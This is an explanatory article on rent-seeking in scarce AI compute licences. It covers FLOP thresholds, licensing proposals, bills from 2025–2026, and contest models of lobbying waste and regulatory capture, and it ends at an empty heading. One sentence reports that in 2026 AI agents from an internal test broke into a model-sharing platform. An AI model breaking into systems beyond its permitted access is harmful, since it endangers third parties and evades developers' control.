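# Rent-seeking in the allocation of scarce AI compute licences

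## Compute licences and the rents they create

A compute licence is a government permission that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer needs before training a model above a set size, or before obtaining the chips to do so. No government appears to license training itself. The United States does license exports of advanced AI chips, and since 2023 researchers and legislators have proposed schemes that would cover training too. If a government issues fewer licences than developers want, each one is worth money, and firms will spend money to get one. Economists call this rent-seeking, which means spending resources to obtain such a gain instead of to produce something. They have studied it for half a century, mostly in import quotas, radio spectrum, pollution permits and tariffs, and nearly any prediction about compute licences has to start from that work.

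### Compute, training runs and thresholds

Compute is the processing that AI chips do. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A training run is the one large computation in which a developer makes a model from data, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs improve. The size of the run is the total number of operations it uses. American proposals repeatedly use the figure of 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second would take 10^7 seconds, a little under four months, to perform that many.

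A FLOP threshold is a number of computing operations above which some legal duty begins. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) offers 10^26 as an example and explains the appeal of such a threshold. It is simple and objective, developers know before starting a run whether they will cross it, and since compute is expensive, anyone who does can probably afford to comply. The paper also notes a weakness. Algorithms improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, and a fixed threshold will miss models as capable as those it once covered.

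### Standards, caps and export licences

Three quite different instruments go by the name of licence, and they create rents of different sizes.

A standards-based licence goes to every applicant who meets published conditions, with no limit on the number issued. Driving licences work this way. For a training run, the conditions might include protecting the finished model against theft and assessing its dangers beforehand.

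Under a compute cap, the government fixes the total compute, or the number of runs, that it will license in a period, and divides that total into compute permits. An applicant can then satisfy every safety condition and still receive no permit because they have run out, so the government needs a way to allocate them. It can sell the permits, draw lots, or give them away by a formula, such as one based on past use (free allocation to incumbents, or grandfathering). It can also leave the choice to an official's judgement (discretionary allocation), perhaps through a comparative hearing, in which officials weigh the applications against one another on merit. The government must also decide whether holders may trade their permits.

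An export licence for chips applies a step earlier. It is permission from the exporting country's government to ship hardware to a particular buyer or destination. It need not concern any particular training run, but it determines who can own the hardware needed for one. Of the three instruments, only export licences have a real operating record in AI, and their rules are still changing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress to put stricter chip controls into the year-end defence bill.

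### Where the rent comes from

A rent is the gain from holding a licence beyond what the holder paid for it and beyond the normal return on the activity. Ordinary profit on chips, engineers and electricity is not rent. Suppose a government allows two training runs a year above some size and gives the two licences away. If each licence would resell for $3 billion, the developers who receive them gain a total rent of $6 billion. If the government had charged $1 billion for each licence, the rent would have been $4 billion. At $3 billion each, there would have been no rent, and the treasury would have the $6 billion.

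A permit's value comes entirely from scarcity, since nobody pays for a permit that anyone can get freely. As a cap tightens relative to what developers want to train, the price of each permit rises. The total value of all permits does not rise indefinitely, because a cap of zero leaves no permits to hold.

A standards-based licence still creates a rent, because meeting the standards costs money and much of that cost is the same for a small developer as for a large one. If compliance costs $50 million, a company that spends $50 billion a year will hardly notice, while a start-up with $200 million in the bank loses a quarter of it before training anything. Some start-ups will stay out, and the companies already in the market can charge more than they could have with the extra rivals. Their gain is usually smaller than under a cap, because once their extra profit grows well beyond the cost of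 compliance, another company will find it worthwhile to comply and enter. That limit holds only as long as the incumbents cannot push the standards up. If they can, the licensing body is moving towards regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it regulates instead of the public.

### Waste, favouritism and misallocation

A rent by itself only transfers value. In the example, $6 billion has gone to two companies, which other people may reasonably resent, but society as a whole has lost nothing. The damage comes from what people do to get the rent and from who ends up with the licence. This damage takes three forms, and a rule that fixes one can easily make another worse.

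One problem is that competing for permits wastes resources. If all the applicants for the two permits together spend $4 billion on lobbyists, lawyers, thousand-page applications and data centres built only to make them look like serious contenders, they use up two thirds of the rent. The share of a rent that people use up competing for it, counting both winners' and losers' spending, is called dissipation.

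Favouritism is a different problem, in which the official picks a friend, a donor or a company that promises a factory in a politically useful district. It need not waste much, since a bribe, for instance, mostly just moves money from a firm to an official. But the public can no longer trust the reasons for the decision, which is serious with frontier AI because the same official may also judge whether a training run is safe.

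Misallocation is the loss when a licence goes to someone other than the applicant who would make the best use of it. If the licence holder can get only $1 billion of value from its training run, but a rejected developer could have got $4 billion and the rules forbid resale, then $3 billion of value is lost. Best use has to include safety, so the highest bid is an imperfect guide to who should hold the licence. A careless developer might well outbid a careful one, because other people would bear most of the harm from an accident.

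Favouritism, poor selection and wasteful spending on applications can occur separately. A minister might give a permit to his cousin's company, which might also be the best developer in the country. An honest panel might choose well and still lead twenty firms to spend ruinous sums on their applications.

### The legal position at the end of 2026

No jurisdiction appears to require a licence before a training run. Laws in force that set compute thresholds instead require developers who cross them to notify, test or report. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and requires developers to publish safety information and report critical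 incidents.

American federal law has less than that. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump rescinded it soon after he returned to office, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Trump signed his own order in June 2026, which, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before public release. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the United Kingdom still has no comprehensive AI statute.

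### The licensing proposal of 2023

Anderljung and colleagues made the fullest early case for licensing in a white paper. They distinguished a licence to deploy a model widely, which resembles the approval a drug needs before sale, from a licence to develop one. Development licences are rarer in other industries, but the paper cites precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing, and American laboratories must register with the government before handling certain dangerous pathogens.

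They argued that licensing should extend back to development because a model can do harm before its release. Thieves may steal it, or the developer may use it internally and never sell it. This argument gained force in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began in an internal OpenAI test, with a model the company had not released. A deployment licence would therefore not have applied.

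Anderljung and colleagues described a standards-based licence. A developer would have to secure its models against theft, keep registers of risks and incidents, and assess the risks before each new run. The scheme does not limit the number of licences. They thought licensing made sense only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and that it might be excessive for the systems of 2023.

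The paper warns that licensing could centralise power in the companies that hold the licences. Narrow political interests, or a corrupt government, could abuse the power to decide who may build frontier AI. Regulators would also depend on the industry for expertise, and so might drift towards its view. The paper suggests subsidies for smaller developers, independent sources of expertise, a wide range of interest groups in rule-making, and "cooling off" periods before a former regulator may work for a regulated company. Several of the 24 listed authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which would have been among the first licence holders. Their affiliations illustrate the reliance on industry expertise that the paper describes, but they are no reason to dismiss its argument, which includes warnings about incumbents.

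These warnings are about a scheme that gives every qualified applicant a licence. Each warning would matter more under a compute cap, because officials would have to turn some qualified applicants away.

### The bills since then

The best-known American bill with a compute threshold would restrict deployment rather than require a licence for training. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers set during training) on request. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

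The text requires firms to take part as a condition of deployment but sets no pass mark. Officials would therefore have no scarce favour to grant, though a firm might still care a good deal about how quickly the department dealt with it. Licensing could come later, because within 360 days the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan that recommends, among other things, licensing requirements and ways to monitor the use of AI hardware.

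Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026 (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), but the Speaker signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections. By the end of September, talks on a bipartisan Senate safety bill had also stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Two bipartisan House bills would not license training either. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. It has no FLOP threshold and instead covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The FRONTIER Act would license outside assessors of AI companies and let the commerce secretary suspend development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN,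 2026, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go much further with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on 3 September 2026 and unveiled on 23 September. The bill would permanently prohibit systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could disempower humanity, and would pause other advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, says 10^25 operations would trigger the pause and places both versions of the bill in committee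 after the elections.

The pause amounts to a cap of zero, so there would be no permits to compete for. Companies with strong models already on sale would still gain if the pause left those models alone and kept newer rivals out. The approvals issued after the pause would be the closest thing to a compute licence in any of these American bills. The size of the rents they created would depend on rules the new department would still have to write.

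None of this is close to becoming law. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump, who has resisted calls for more federal oversight, will remain president. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects new bills on frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

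Britain has its own ban bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the non-profit ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it, but the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers left room for narrower measures against national-security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Such bills rarely pass without government backing, and Mondaq thought this one unlikely to get much beyond its second reading, due on 13 November.

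The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign ControlAI, classes compute as a "precursor resource". The larger suppliers that ministers designate would have to record who their customers are, how much compute each one gets and, as far as the supplier knows, what it is for. They would also have to report regularly to the government on their total capacity and their largest customers' shares of it. The bill would monitor compute without requiring a permit to buy it, but a government that wanted to enforce a compute cap would first have to collect much the same information.

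## How competition for licences uses up resources

Economists have argued since 1967 about how much of a licence's value firms will use up competing for it. Their answers range from a small part to all of it, depending mostly on how many firms can compete and how much an extra dollar improves a firm's chances.

### Tullock and the missing profits

The theory of rent-seeking grew out of a puzzle about monopoly. Suppose a product costs $10 to make and sells for $10, and people buy 100 units. A monopolist then raises the price to $12, and sales fall to 80. The remaining buyers pay $160 more in total. The people who gave up the other 20 units valued them at between $10 and $12 each, so they lose about $20 of benefit. Economists in the 1950s counted only the $20 as a loss to society, because the $160 had merely moved from the buyers to the monopolist.

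Gordon Tullock (2003) recalls in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* that estimates made this way put the cost of monopoly in the United States below a tenth of one per cent of national product, an awkward result for economists, who had long denounced monopoly. Harvey Leibenstein suggested that sheltered firms let their costs rise because nothing forces them to be efficient. Tullock doubted that owners would pass up money they could spend. In a 1967 article, he proposed that monopolists had already spent much of the profit on getting the monopoly. If a firm can earn $100 by driving out its rivals, and doing so costs $99, it will go ahead, and its books will show a profit of $1.

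Tullock was most interested in firms that sought government protection. These firms spend money on lawyers and lobbyists who could have been doing something else. He compared this with theft. A burglar gains roughly what his victim loses, but the burglar's time and the householder's spending on locks are additional losses.

The rent on a free compute permit corresponds to the $160. Someone may keep it as a gain, or firms may spend most of it competing for permits before the government announces the winners.

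### Krueger's import licences

The term rent-seeking comes from Anne Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), which deals mainly with import licences in developing countries. Krueger described three ways of competing for a licence.

When officials allocated import licences in proportion to factory capacity, as in India, firms built factories. A firm could profit from enlarging a partly idle plant because the extra capacity brought it more licences, even if the national total never changed. When officials divided licences in proportion to applications, more traders applied. Almost anyone could become an importer, so the country ended up with many importers, each too small to operate cheaply and making an ordinary living. When officials decided case by case, firms did both and also tried to influence the officials by travelling to the capital or moving their offices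 there, paying bribes, and hiring officials' relatives or the officials themselves after they retired.

AI developers could compete for compute permits in much the same way, by building data centres, setting up affiliates that apply separately, and hiring the licensing body's former staff. Krueger remarks that people who behave like this seldom think of themselves as rent-seekers. The spending is part of an ordinary business's budget for new plant or travel.

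She models how much a whole country loses through the competition. The country grows food, exports some of it and imports consumer goods in return. People either farm or distribute imports, and each unit of imports takes a fixed amount of labour to distribute. The more people farm, the less each additional farmer adds to the harvest.

Under free trade, people move between farming and distributing imports until both pay the same. If the government then limits imports, the country needs fewer distributors, so some of them go back to farming and the farm wage falls a little. Scarcity also raises the price of imports. The remaining distributors now earn more than farmers, and the difference is the rent. If nobody competed for it, the country as a whole would be as well off as under a tariff that cut imports by the same amount. The only difference would be that the distributors, rather than the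 treasury, received the money.

But people do compete for it. They leave the farms to seek licences, and they keep leaving until the average income in distribution, counting those who fail to get a licence, has dropped to the farm wage:

$$w = \frac{pM}{D+S}$$

Here *w* is the farm wage, *p* is what distributors charge for handling a unit of imports, *M* is the quantity of imports the government allows, *D* is the number of people it takes to distribute them, and *S* is the number of extra people who are there only to seek licences. Multiplying out gives

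$$pM - wD = wS$$

The left side is the total rent, which is the distributors' takings minus what they would have earned farming. The right side is what the licence-seekers would have earned farming. Suppose the farm wage is $100 a week, the permitted imports need 50 distributors, and takings come to $10,000 a week. A hundred people will then share the trade, and 50 of them will contribute nothing to it. The rent is $5,000 a week, which equals the value of the food those 50 could have grown.

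The limit keeps imports the same, but the country produces less food. The total loss is therefore the loss from an equivalent tariff plus the value of the rents. Krueger adds that this total somewhat overstates what the country could recover, since each person who returned to farming would add less food than the one before.

The exact equality depends on open entry and on people valuing a 50% chance of $200 the same as a certain $100. Even without these conditions, output falls and imports stay the same whenever anyone leaves productive work to compete for licences.

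The model contradicted economists' usual preference for quotas over outright bans and for many importers over one. A ban can do less economic harm than a quota because it leaves no licences to compete for. Giving every licence to a single firm can leave the country richer than dividing them among many, because no other firm then competes for them. Rents are largest where buyers will pay almost any price to keep buying, as frontier developers might well do, so competition for licences wastes the most resources there.

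Krueger thought this left governments with a dilemma, because restricting who may compete saves resources but openly favours one group, while open competition looks fairer but uses more resources. For example, allowing only the three largest AI developers to apply for a compute permit would greatly reduce spending on applications, but it would also give those companies control of the market.

### Posner's ten firms

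Krueger put a very high value on the import licences of India and Turkey, but David Henderson points out in an encyclopedia entry that she did not estimate how much of that value people used up competing for them. Richard Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, reasoned that they should use up all of it. He assumed that anyone can try to become a monopolist, and that firms keep spending until an extra dollar raises their expected winnings by only a dollar.

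Richard Posner imagined ten firms with equal chances of winning a monopoly worth $1 million. Each will spend up to $100,000 trying to get it. If they all spend that much, the winner comes out $900,000 ahead, the other nine lose $100,000 each, and together they have used up the whole million. Economists call this full dissipation. It would also explain why the costs are so hard to find, since nine tenths of them are spent on failed attempts. An investigator who looks only at the winner sees a large profit and a small lobbying bill.

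Posner's second assumption was that competing does not become more expensive as more firms do it. He conceded that this matters. If few people know how a new licensing agency works, firms will bid up the fees of those who do. A consultant who charges $2 million for work she would have done for $500,000 costs society $500,000. The other $1.5 million is a transfer to her, so the firms' spending overstates the waste.

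### Tullock's contest

Posner's firms stop only when there is nothing left to gain. In 1980 Tullock published a more flexible model, in which the result depends on how strongly the decision responds to spending. The contest works like a raffle. Each applicant buys tickets, and the official draws one. If applicant *i* spends *x*<sub>i</sub>, its chance of winning is

$$p_i = \frac{x_i^r}{\sum_j x_j^r}$$

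where the sum runs over all the applicants. The exponent *r* measures how much money matters. At *r* = 1, a firm that doubles its spending doubles its tickets. At *r* = 0.5 it has to spend four times as much to double them. At *r* = 0 the draw ignores spending altogether, and as *r* grows very large the biggest spender almost always wins.

The formula suits many kinds of rivalry. Corchón's *The theory of contests* uses the version with *r* = 1 to model two political parties that buy advertising before an election.

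Each applicant wants to maximise its chance of winning times the value of the prize, *V*, minus what it spends. It therefore adds money until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar. With *n* equal applicants, each of them ends up spending *rV*(*n* − 1)/*n*², so the total is

$$\frac{rV(n-1)}{n}$$

Suppose five developers compete for one compute licence worth $10 billion. At *r* = 1, each spends $1.6 billion, for a total of $8 billion. Each has a 20 per cent chance of winning, worth $2 billion, so its average gain after spending is $0.4 billion. Spending more would not help. An extra $1 billion, for example, would raise a developer's chance to about 29 per cent, which is worth only $0.9 billion more. At *r* = 0.5, each spends $0.8 billion, for a total of $4 billion.

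The number of applicants matters as well:

| Applicants for a $10 billion licence | Total spending at *r* = 0.5 | Total spending at *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |
| 5 | $4 billion | $8 billion |
| 20 | $4.75 billion | $9.5 billion |

Tullock's model predicts Posner's full dissipation at *r* = 1 when the number of applicants becomes very large. With the ten firms in Posner's example, each would spend $90,000, leaving a tenth of the prize unspent. At *r* = 0.5, applicants never use up more than half the prize, however many of them there are. A government can therefore reduce the waste by admitting fewer applicants, though this brings the favouritism that Krueger warned of, or by making its decision harder to influence.

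A decision that nobody can influence can still be a bad one. Posner gives the example of trade unions that prevented competition for membership by reserving it for white workers or members' sons. Applicants could not buy those qualifications, so they wasted little money trying.

Under the formula, five applicants would together spend the value of the whole prize at *r* = 1.25. Above that, predicted spending exceeds the prize, which cannot be right because each firm would do better by not applying. In such a contest, firms have to make their spending unpredictable. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries show in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* that total spending will not exceed the prize on average, but may do so in a particular contest. Where the highest spender always wins, total spending exceeds the prize in 44 to 50 per cent of contests, depending on the number of participants.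 These figures assume perfectly rational players, and people in laboratory experiments often overspend even at *r* = 1.

### A fixed formula can be a contest too

Suppose the government wants to keep officials out of the allocation, so it shares $10 billion worth of compute permits among developers in proportion to their installed data-centre capacity. A developer with a fifth of the capacity gets a fifth of the permits, whereas in the raffle at *r* = 1, a developer with a fifth of the spending had a one-in-five chance of the whole prize. Average winnings are the same, so a developer that cares only about averages will behave the same way in both.

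*The Near-Equivalence of Tariffs and Quotas* (Lake and Linask, 2015) models import licences in which firms hire workers to seek licences and each firm's share of the licences equals its share of those workers. Each firm ends up spending *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*² on them, exactly as in Tullock's contest. By the same formula, five developers would each build $1.6 billion of capacity that they had no other use for, and each would receive a fifth of the permits, the same share as if none of them had built anything. As in Krueger's account of the Indian factories, this waste involves no bribes or judgement by officials.

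The $1.6 billion figure is for developers that start with no data centres. If each of the five already owns $50 billion worth that it wants anyway, spending another $1 billion raises its share from 20 to about 20.3 per cent and brings in only $32 million more in permits. Few developers would build for that reason alone, though a 3 per cent bonus every year might persuade some. The waste is therefore greatest when permits are worth a lot relative to existing capacity. It disappears if the government counts only capacity built before anyone expected the rule.

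### Bhagwati's wider category

The trade economist Jagdish Bhagwati thought the term "rent-seeking" was too narrow. In 1982 he wrote about "directly unproductive, profit-seeking" activities, which earn money for the people who do them but produce no goods or services. These include competing for an existing licence and lobbying to have licences introduced or abolished.

Bhagwati sorted these activities by whether government policy distorts the economy before they begin and after they end. When developers compete for permits under a badly designed cap, the distortion is there before and after. Incumbents who persuade the government to impose a needless cap create a distortion, and newcomers who successfully campaign against that cap remove it. If incumbents lobby for a needless cap, newcomers lobby against it and the government does nothing, the economy is undistorted before and after, but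 both sides have spent money on lobbying.

Rent-seeking spending in an undistorted economy is always a loss, but the result is less clear where a distortion already exists. A campaign that removes a harmful rule may be worth its cost. Even a wasteful fight over licences can do some good if it draws people out of an industry that subsidies have made too large, because society then loses less than their salaries suggest. A cap on AI compute that prevents serious accidents, however, corrects a problem rather than creating a distortion, and society could lose far more than the campaigners' time from a campaign to abolish it.

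Charging for permits doesn't necessarily end the competition, because people can compete for the revenue instead. Lake and Linask cite work by Bhagwati and T. N. Srinivasan, who pointed out in 1980 that a tariff raises revenue and that people will spend resources lobbying for a share of it. Similarly, if a treasury sold compute permits for $10 billion, many people would lobby over how to use the money.

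### How well the assumptions hold

Most of these models assume that all applicants are alike. If two developers in a contest with *r* = 1 both value the licence at $10 billion, they spend $5 billion between them. If one values it at $10 billion and the other at $2 billion, they spend only about $1.7 billion, because the weaker developer has little reason to spend much and the stronger one can usually win without doing so. The stronger developer wins with probability 5/6. Otherwise the licence goes to a developer that can get $8 billion less out of it, so there is less waste but more misallocation. Adding several strong applicants raises spending again, since they compete mainly with one another.

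*Rent Seeking* (International Monetary Fund, 2016) reaches a similar result for whole economies. In its model, rent-seeking has a fixed cost and people cannot borrow freely, so only the wealthy can afford it. When people also differ in productivity, some wealthy people prefer to keep producing, and the loss to society is typically smaller. An expensive application process for compute licences could likewise keep out start-ups, as compliance costs can, and so reduce total spending on competing for licences.

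Most of the models also assume that firms are indifferent to risk, but a start-up that stakes $1.6 billion on a 20 per cent chance of winning probably cares about the risk a good deal. It may spend less because the cost is certain and the prize is not, or more if it is desperate to avoid losing. There is no general result in the models for which effect is larger. The capacity formula removes most of the risk because every developer that builds receives some permits, so caution would restrain spending less than it would in a contest with a single winner.

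Firms that compete repeatedly for licences may learn to spend less on winning them. If all five developers spent nothing, each would have the same 20 per cent chance and would save $1.6 billion. This truce cannot last in a single contest, because any developer could win the licence with a token sum while the other four spent nothing. Lake and Linask show that firms can sustain the truce if they compete year after year and care enough about the future. In their model, it is easier to sustain for import licences than for tariff revenue, because a firm that breaks the truce to get extra licences has to hire people to distribute the extra imports, which reduces its gain, while extra revenue is simply cash. A developer with extra compute permits would similarly need chips and electricity to use them, but this would deter it much less if it could sell the permits.

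Bribes are harder to classify. A bribe only moves money, but Krueger and Posner both argue that posts that bring in large bribes attract people who spend years trying to get them. Roby Rajan's *Entrepreneurship and Rent Seeking in India* (1988) cites a study of one Indian state's irrigation department, where engineers would pay about 40 times their annual official salary for a two-year posting in a lucrative coastal area. That payment is also a transfer, to whoever controls the appointments. Resources are wasted when people compete through years of study or waiting instead of with cash. Competition for these posts would use up the entire rent only if they were as open to newcomers as distribution is in Krueger's model, and if enough people wanted them for the bribes. That is plausible for an irrigation department in a poor country, but much less so for a small licensing office where bribery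 is rare.

Some of what applicants spend also helps the official to decide. Suppose one of two developers would create $4 billion of value from a licence and the other only $1 billion, and the official can only guess which is which. If the developers spend $1 billion between them on honest evidence, and this raises the official's chance of choosing the better one from 50 to 90 per cent, the average gain is $1.2 billion, which is more than the evidence cost. But nothing keeps spending near the level at which the evidence is worth its cost. Each developer decides how much to spend based on what the licence is worth to it, and has a strong incentive to leave out evidence against itself.

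Gary Becker took a more favourable view of interest-group politics, concluding that political redistribution is efficient. He looked at losses like the $20 in the monopoly example. Arye Hillman and a co-author object that he could reach this conclusion only by leaving out what the groups spend on the contest.

Spending can also produce something useful. Posner gives the example of US airlines when a federal agency kept fares high. They could not compete on price, so they competed on service until their profits fell to normal levels. Passengers got better service, but it was worth less to them than it cost to provide, since otherwise the airlines would have offered it without the high fares.

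How much competition for compute permits wastes depends on who benefits from the spending. Suppose developers can recover half the cost of any data centre they build for the capacity formula by renting it out. Each dollar of building then costs them only 50 cents, so they build $16 billion worth instead of $8 billion. They recover $8 billion and lose the other $8 billion, as much as they would have lost if they could recover nothing. Now suppose the government awards permits for safety research that benefits the public, and developers bear the full cost and keep none of the benefit. They would still spend $8 billion, but if each dollar brought the public 50 cents of benefit, society would get $4 billion back.

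Posner allows that a monopoly prize can be worthwhile if it draws more resources into producing something the market undersupplies, as it may undersupply inventions. Patents rest on this argument. It could reasonably apply to safety research too, provided that officials can tell useful research from research that merely scores well on an application.

Most of these objections suggest that losses are smaller than full dissipation. According to Henderson, Tullock himself had tentatively come to believe by 1993 that spending on rent-seeking in democracies was not very large.

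### The diversion of talent

Salaries may understate the cost of licence-seeking when the people who do it are unusually able. In Krueger's model, everyone is an equally good worker, so each licence-seeker costs the country one farm wage. But if a licence-seeker would otherwise have invented something or built a company, the country also loses much of what others would have gained from it.

Rajan describes this for state and local government jobs in India, which came with secure pay, benefits and sometimes bribes. Candidates spent years and a lot of money preparing for the entrance examinations. There were many times more candidates than posts, and what they learned was rarely useful in any other job. Rajan compares this with France before the Revolution, where the crown sold public offices. Selling offices was not admirable, but the money went to the state and nobody had to spend years preparing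 for examinations.

William Baumol argued in 1990 that societies differ less in how many enterprising people they have than in what those people find worthwhile to do. In imperial China, where official rank was the surest way to wealth, able men devoted much of their lives to the civil service examinations. A year later, Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued that the most talented people go wherever ability earns the highest return, whether or not the work produces anything. They compared countries and found that those with more engineering students grew faster, while those with more law students grew more slowly. This evidence is suggestive at best, because many lawyers do productive work and fast growth may itself lead students to choose engineering.

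Competition for licences may be especially wasteful in frontier AI, because the people who can explain to a regulator how a training run might go wrong are often the ones who could make it safer. If a developer assigns twenty of them to a licence application for six months, the lost safety work could be worth much more than their salaries. The loss would be smaller if preparing the application also led them to find real faults in the planned run.

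## Why officials favour some applicants

The contest formula represents the official only as a rule that turns spending into a chance of winning. Real officials may want re-election, campaign money or a well-paid job after they leave office, and these aims affect how many licences they issue as well as who gets them.

### Stigler and the control of entry

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek rules that keep rivals out. He used the American quota on oil imports to explain why such an industry does not ask the government for cash instead. The quota cost consumers $5 billion a year or more in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. But new firms would have entered refining to collect a cash subsidy, and the existing refiners would have had to share it with them.

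He found plenty of examples among American regulators. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a new major airline since 1938. Truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for new federal licences, yet the number of licensed carriers fell from about 27,500 in 1943 to under 16,000 in 1959, while the freight they hauled grew enormously.

Stigler thought voters put up with this because finding out about it is not worth their effort. An oil quota costs each of them little, and they cannot vote on it separately from everything else a candidate stands for. A refiner has far more at stake and can offer a party both money and votes. According to ProMarket (2021), an online publication from the University of Chicago, Stigler drew here on Mancur Olson's argument that compact groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones.

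Frontier AI developers are a very small group. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) explain that the market tends towards one or a few producers because training a leading model is expensive, while serving each additional customer costs very little. They list regulatory capture among the possible results. On Stigler's theory, these companies would prefer a compute licence to a subsidy and would press for conditions that newcomers find hard to meet. Voters would struggle to judge whether a condition was necessary, since the companies hold most of the relevant facts.

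The theory also suggests who might stop incumbents from getting the rules they want. Stigler found that states were less likely to license occupations whose members work for businesses, which have a reason to resist rules that raise wages. States with a lot of livestock were later to license vets, who serve an identifiable group of farmers. A compute cap would hurt chipmakers and the large companies that buy AI services, and both could afford to fight it. Conditions that burden only start-ups would meet weaker opposition, so incumbents should find them easier to obtain.

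Even an industry that lobbies successfully doesn't get exactly the regulation it wants. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed, but the largest only 3.8 per cent, because small firms had political influence out of proportion to their output. Stigler thought this was typical of industries with many firms. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so there might be few small ones to demand a disproportionate share of compute licences.

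Stigler's statistical tests gave him mixed support. In the early 1930s, states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks and where trucks were less of a threat to railways, as he predicted. But in his tests of when states began licensing eleven occupations, more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. An essay in ProMarket says he overclaimed when he wrote that, as a rule, industry acquires regulation and designs it for its own benefit.

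The economist Sam Peltzman defends a less absolute version of Stigler's view of regulation, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). A rule can do good on balance and still protect incumbents. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective much more easily than small ones, and the costs of the 2010 American bank-safety rules led many smaller banks to close or sell up. So a company's support for regulation reveals little about its motives. Vipra and Korinek mention that by 2023 OpenAI had called for more regulation of AI, but a company might do that because it fears its own technology or because it fears its competitors.

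### Grossman and Helpman's price of a policy

Stigler did not say how much public harm a government would accept in return for a given amount of support. Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, which appeared in its final form in 1994, gave a way to calculate it. In their model of trade policy, each industry lobby tells the government how much it will contribute under every possible policy. The government then chooses the policy that gives the highest value of

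$$G = C + aW$$

Here *C* is the money it would collect, *W* is the welfare of the whole population in dollars, and *a* is how many dollars in contributions would make up for one dollar of lost welfare. Suppose a developer wants a licence that would cost society a net $100 million, and nobody bids against it. The developer must contribute $200 million if *a* is 2, and $5 billion if *a* is 50.

Goldberg and Maggi (1997) tested the model from *Protection for Sale* in a paper of the same title. They used American trade protection in 1983 to estimate *a*, the weight a government gives public welfare relative to political contributions, and were surprised to get a figure between 50 and 88. A government that gave welfare that much weight would sell very few decisions that did obvious harm.

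The government might still give valuable licences away. *W* includes developers' income along with everyone else's, so giving a developer a permit that it would have bought for $3 billion moves that sum from the treasury to the developer and leaves *W* unchanged. Even at *a* = 88, a small contribution would be enough to persuade the government to give the permit away.

The model also assumes that the government knows what each policy would do to *W*. If only the developer knows about a fault in its safety plan that will cause $100 million of damage, the government will count the damage as zero and charge nothing for it. Even a government that cares a lot about public welfare therefore protects it poorly when the applicants hold most of the technical facts.

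With few applicants, what the winner pays depends mainly on how much the licence is worth to the runner-up. If it is worth $10 billion to one developer and $2 billion to another, and the public would do equally well with either, the first developer needs to offer only a little over $2 billion. The original model treats each industry as a single lobby. Bombardini adapts it so that individual firms decide whether to lobby and how much to give, which better suits a contest among a few large developers.

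Lobbies do not always want the most efficient kind of help. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman find in *Common Agency and Coordination* that lobbies use only cash transfers when they can ask for them, but then have to compete with one another for the cash. AI developers might prefer free permits, which are of little use to other industries, to a fund that every industry would compete for.

Song (2008), in *Protection for Sale*, objects that the model lets lobbies set the agenda, has them offer a price for every conceivable policy, and leaves out the legislative process. *Selling 'Protection for Sale'* questions how relevant this line of theory is to actual trade policy, despite the statistical support that others claim for it. For compute licences, the model fits the politicians who write the rules better than the civil servants who apply them, since civil servants have no campaigns to pay for.

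### Shleifer and Vishny's shortages

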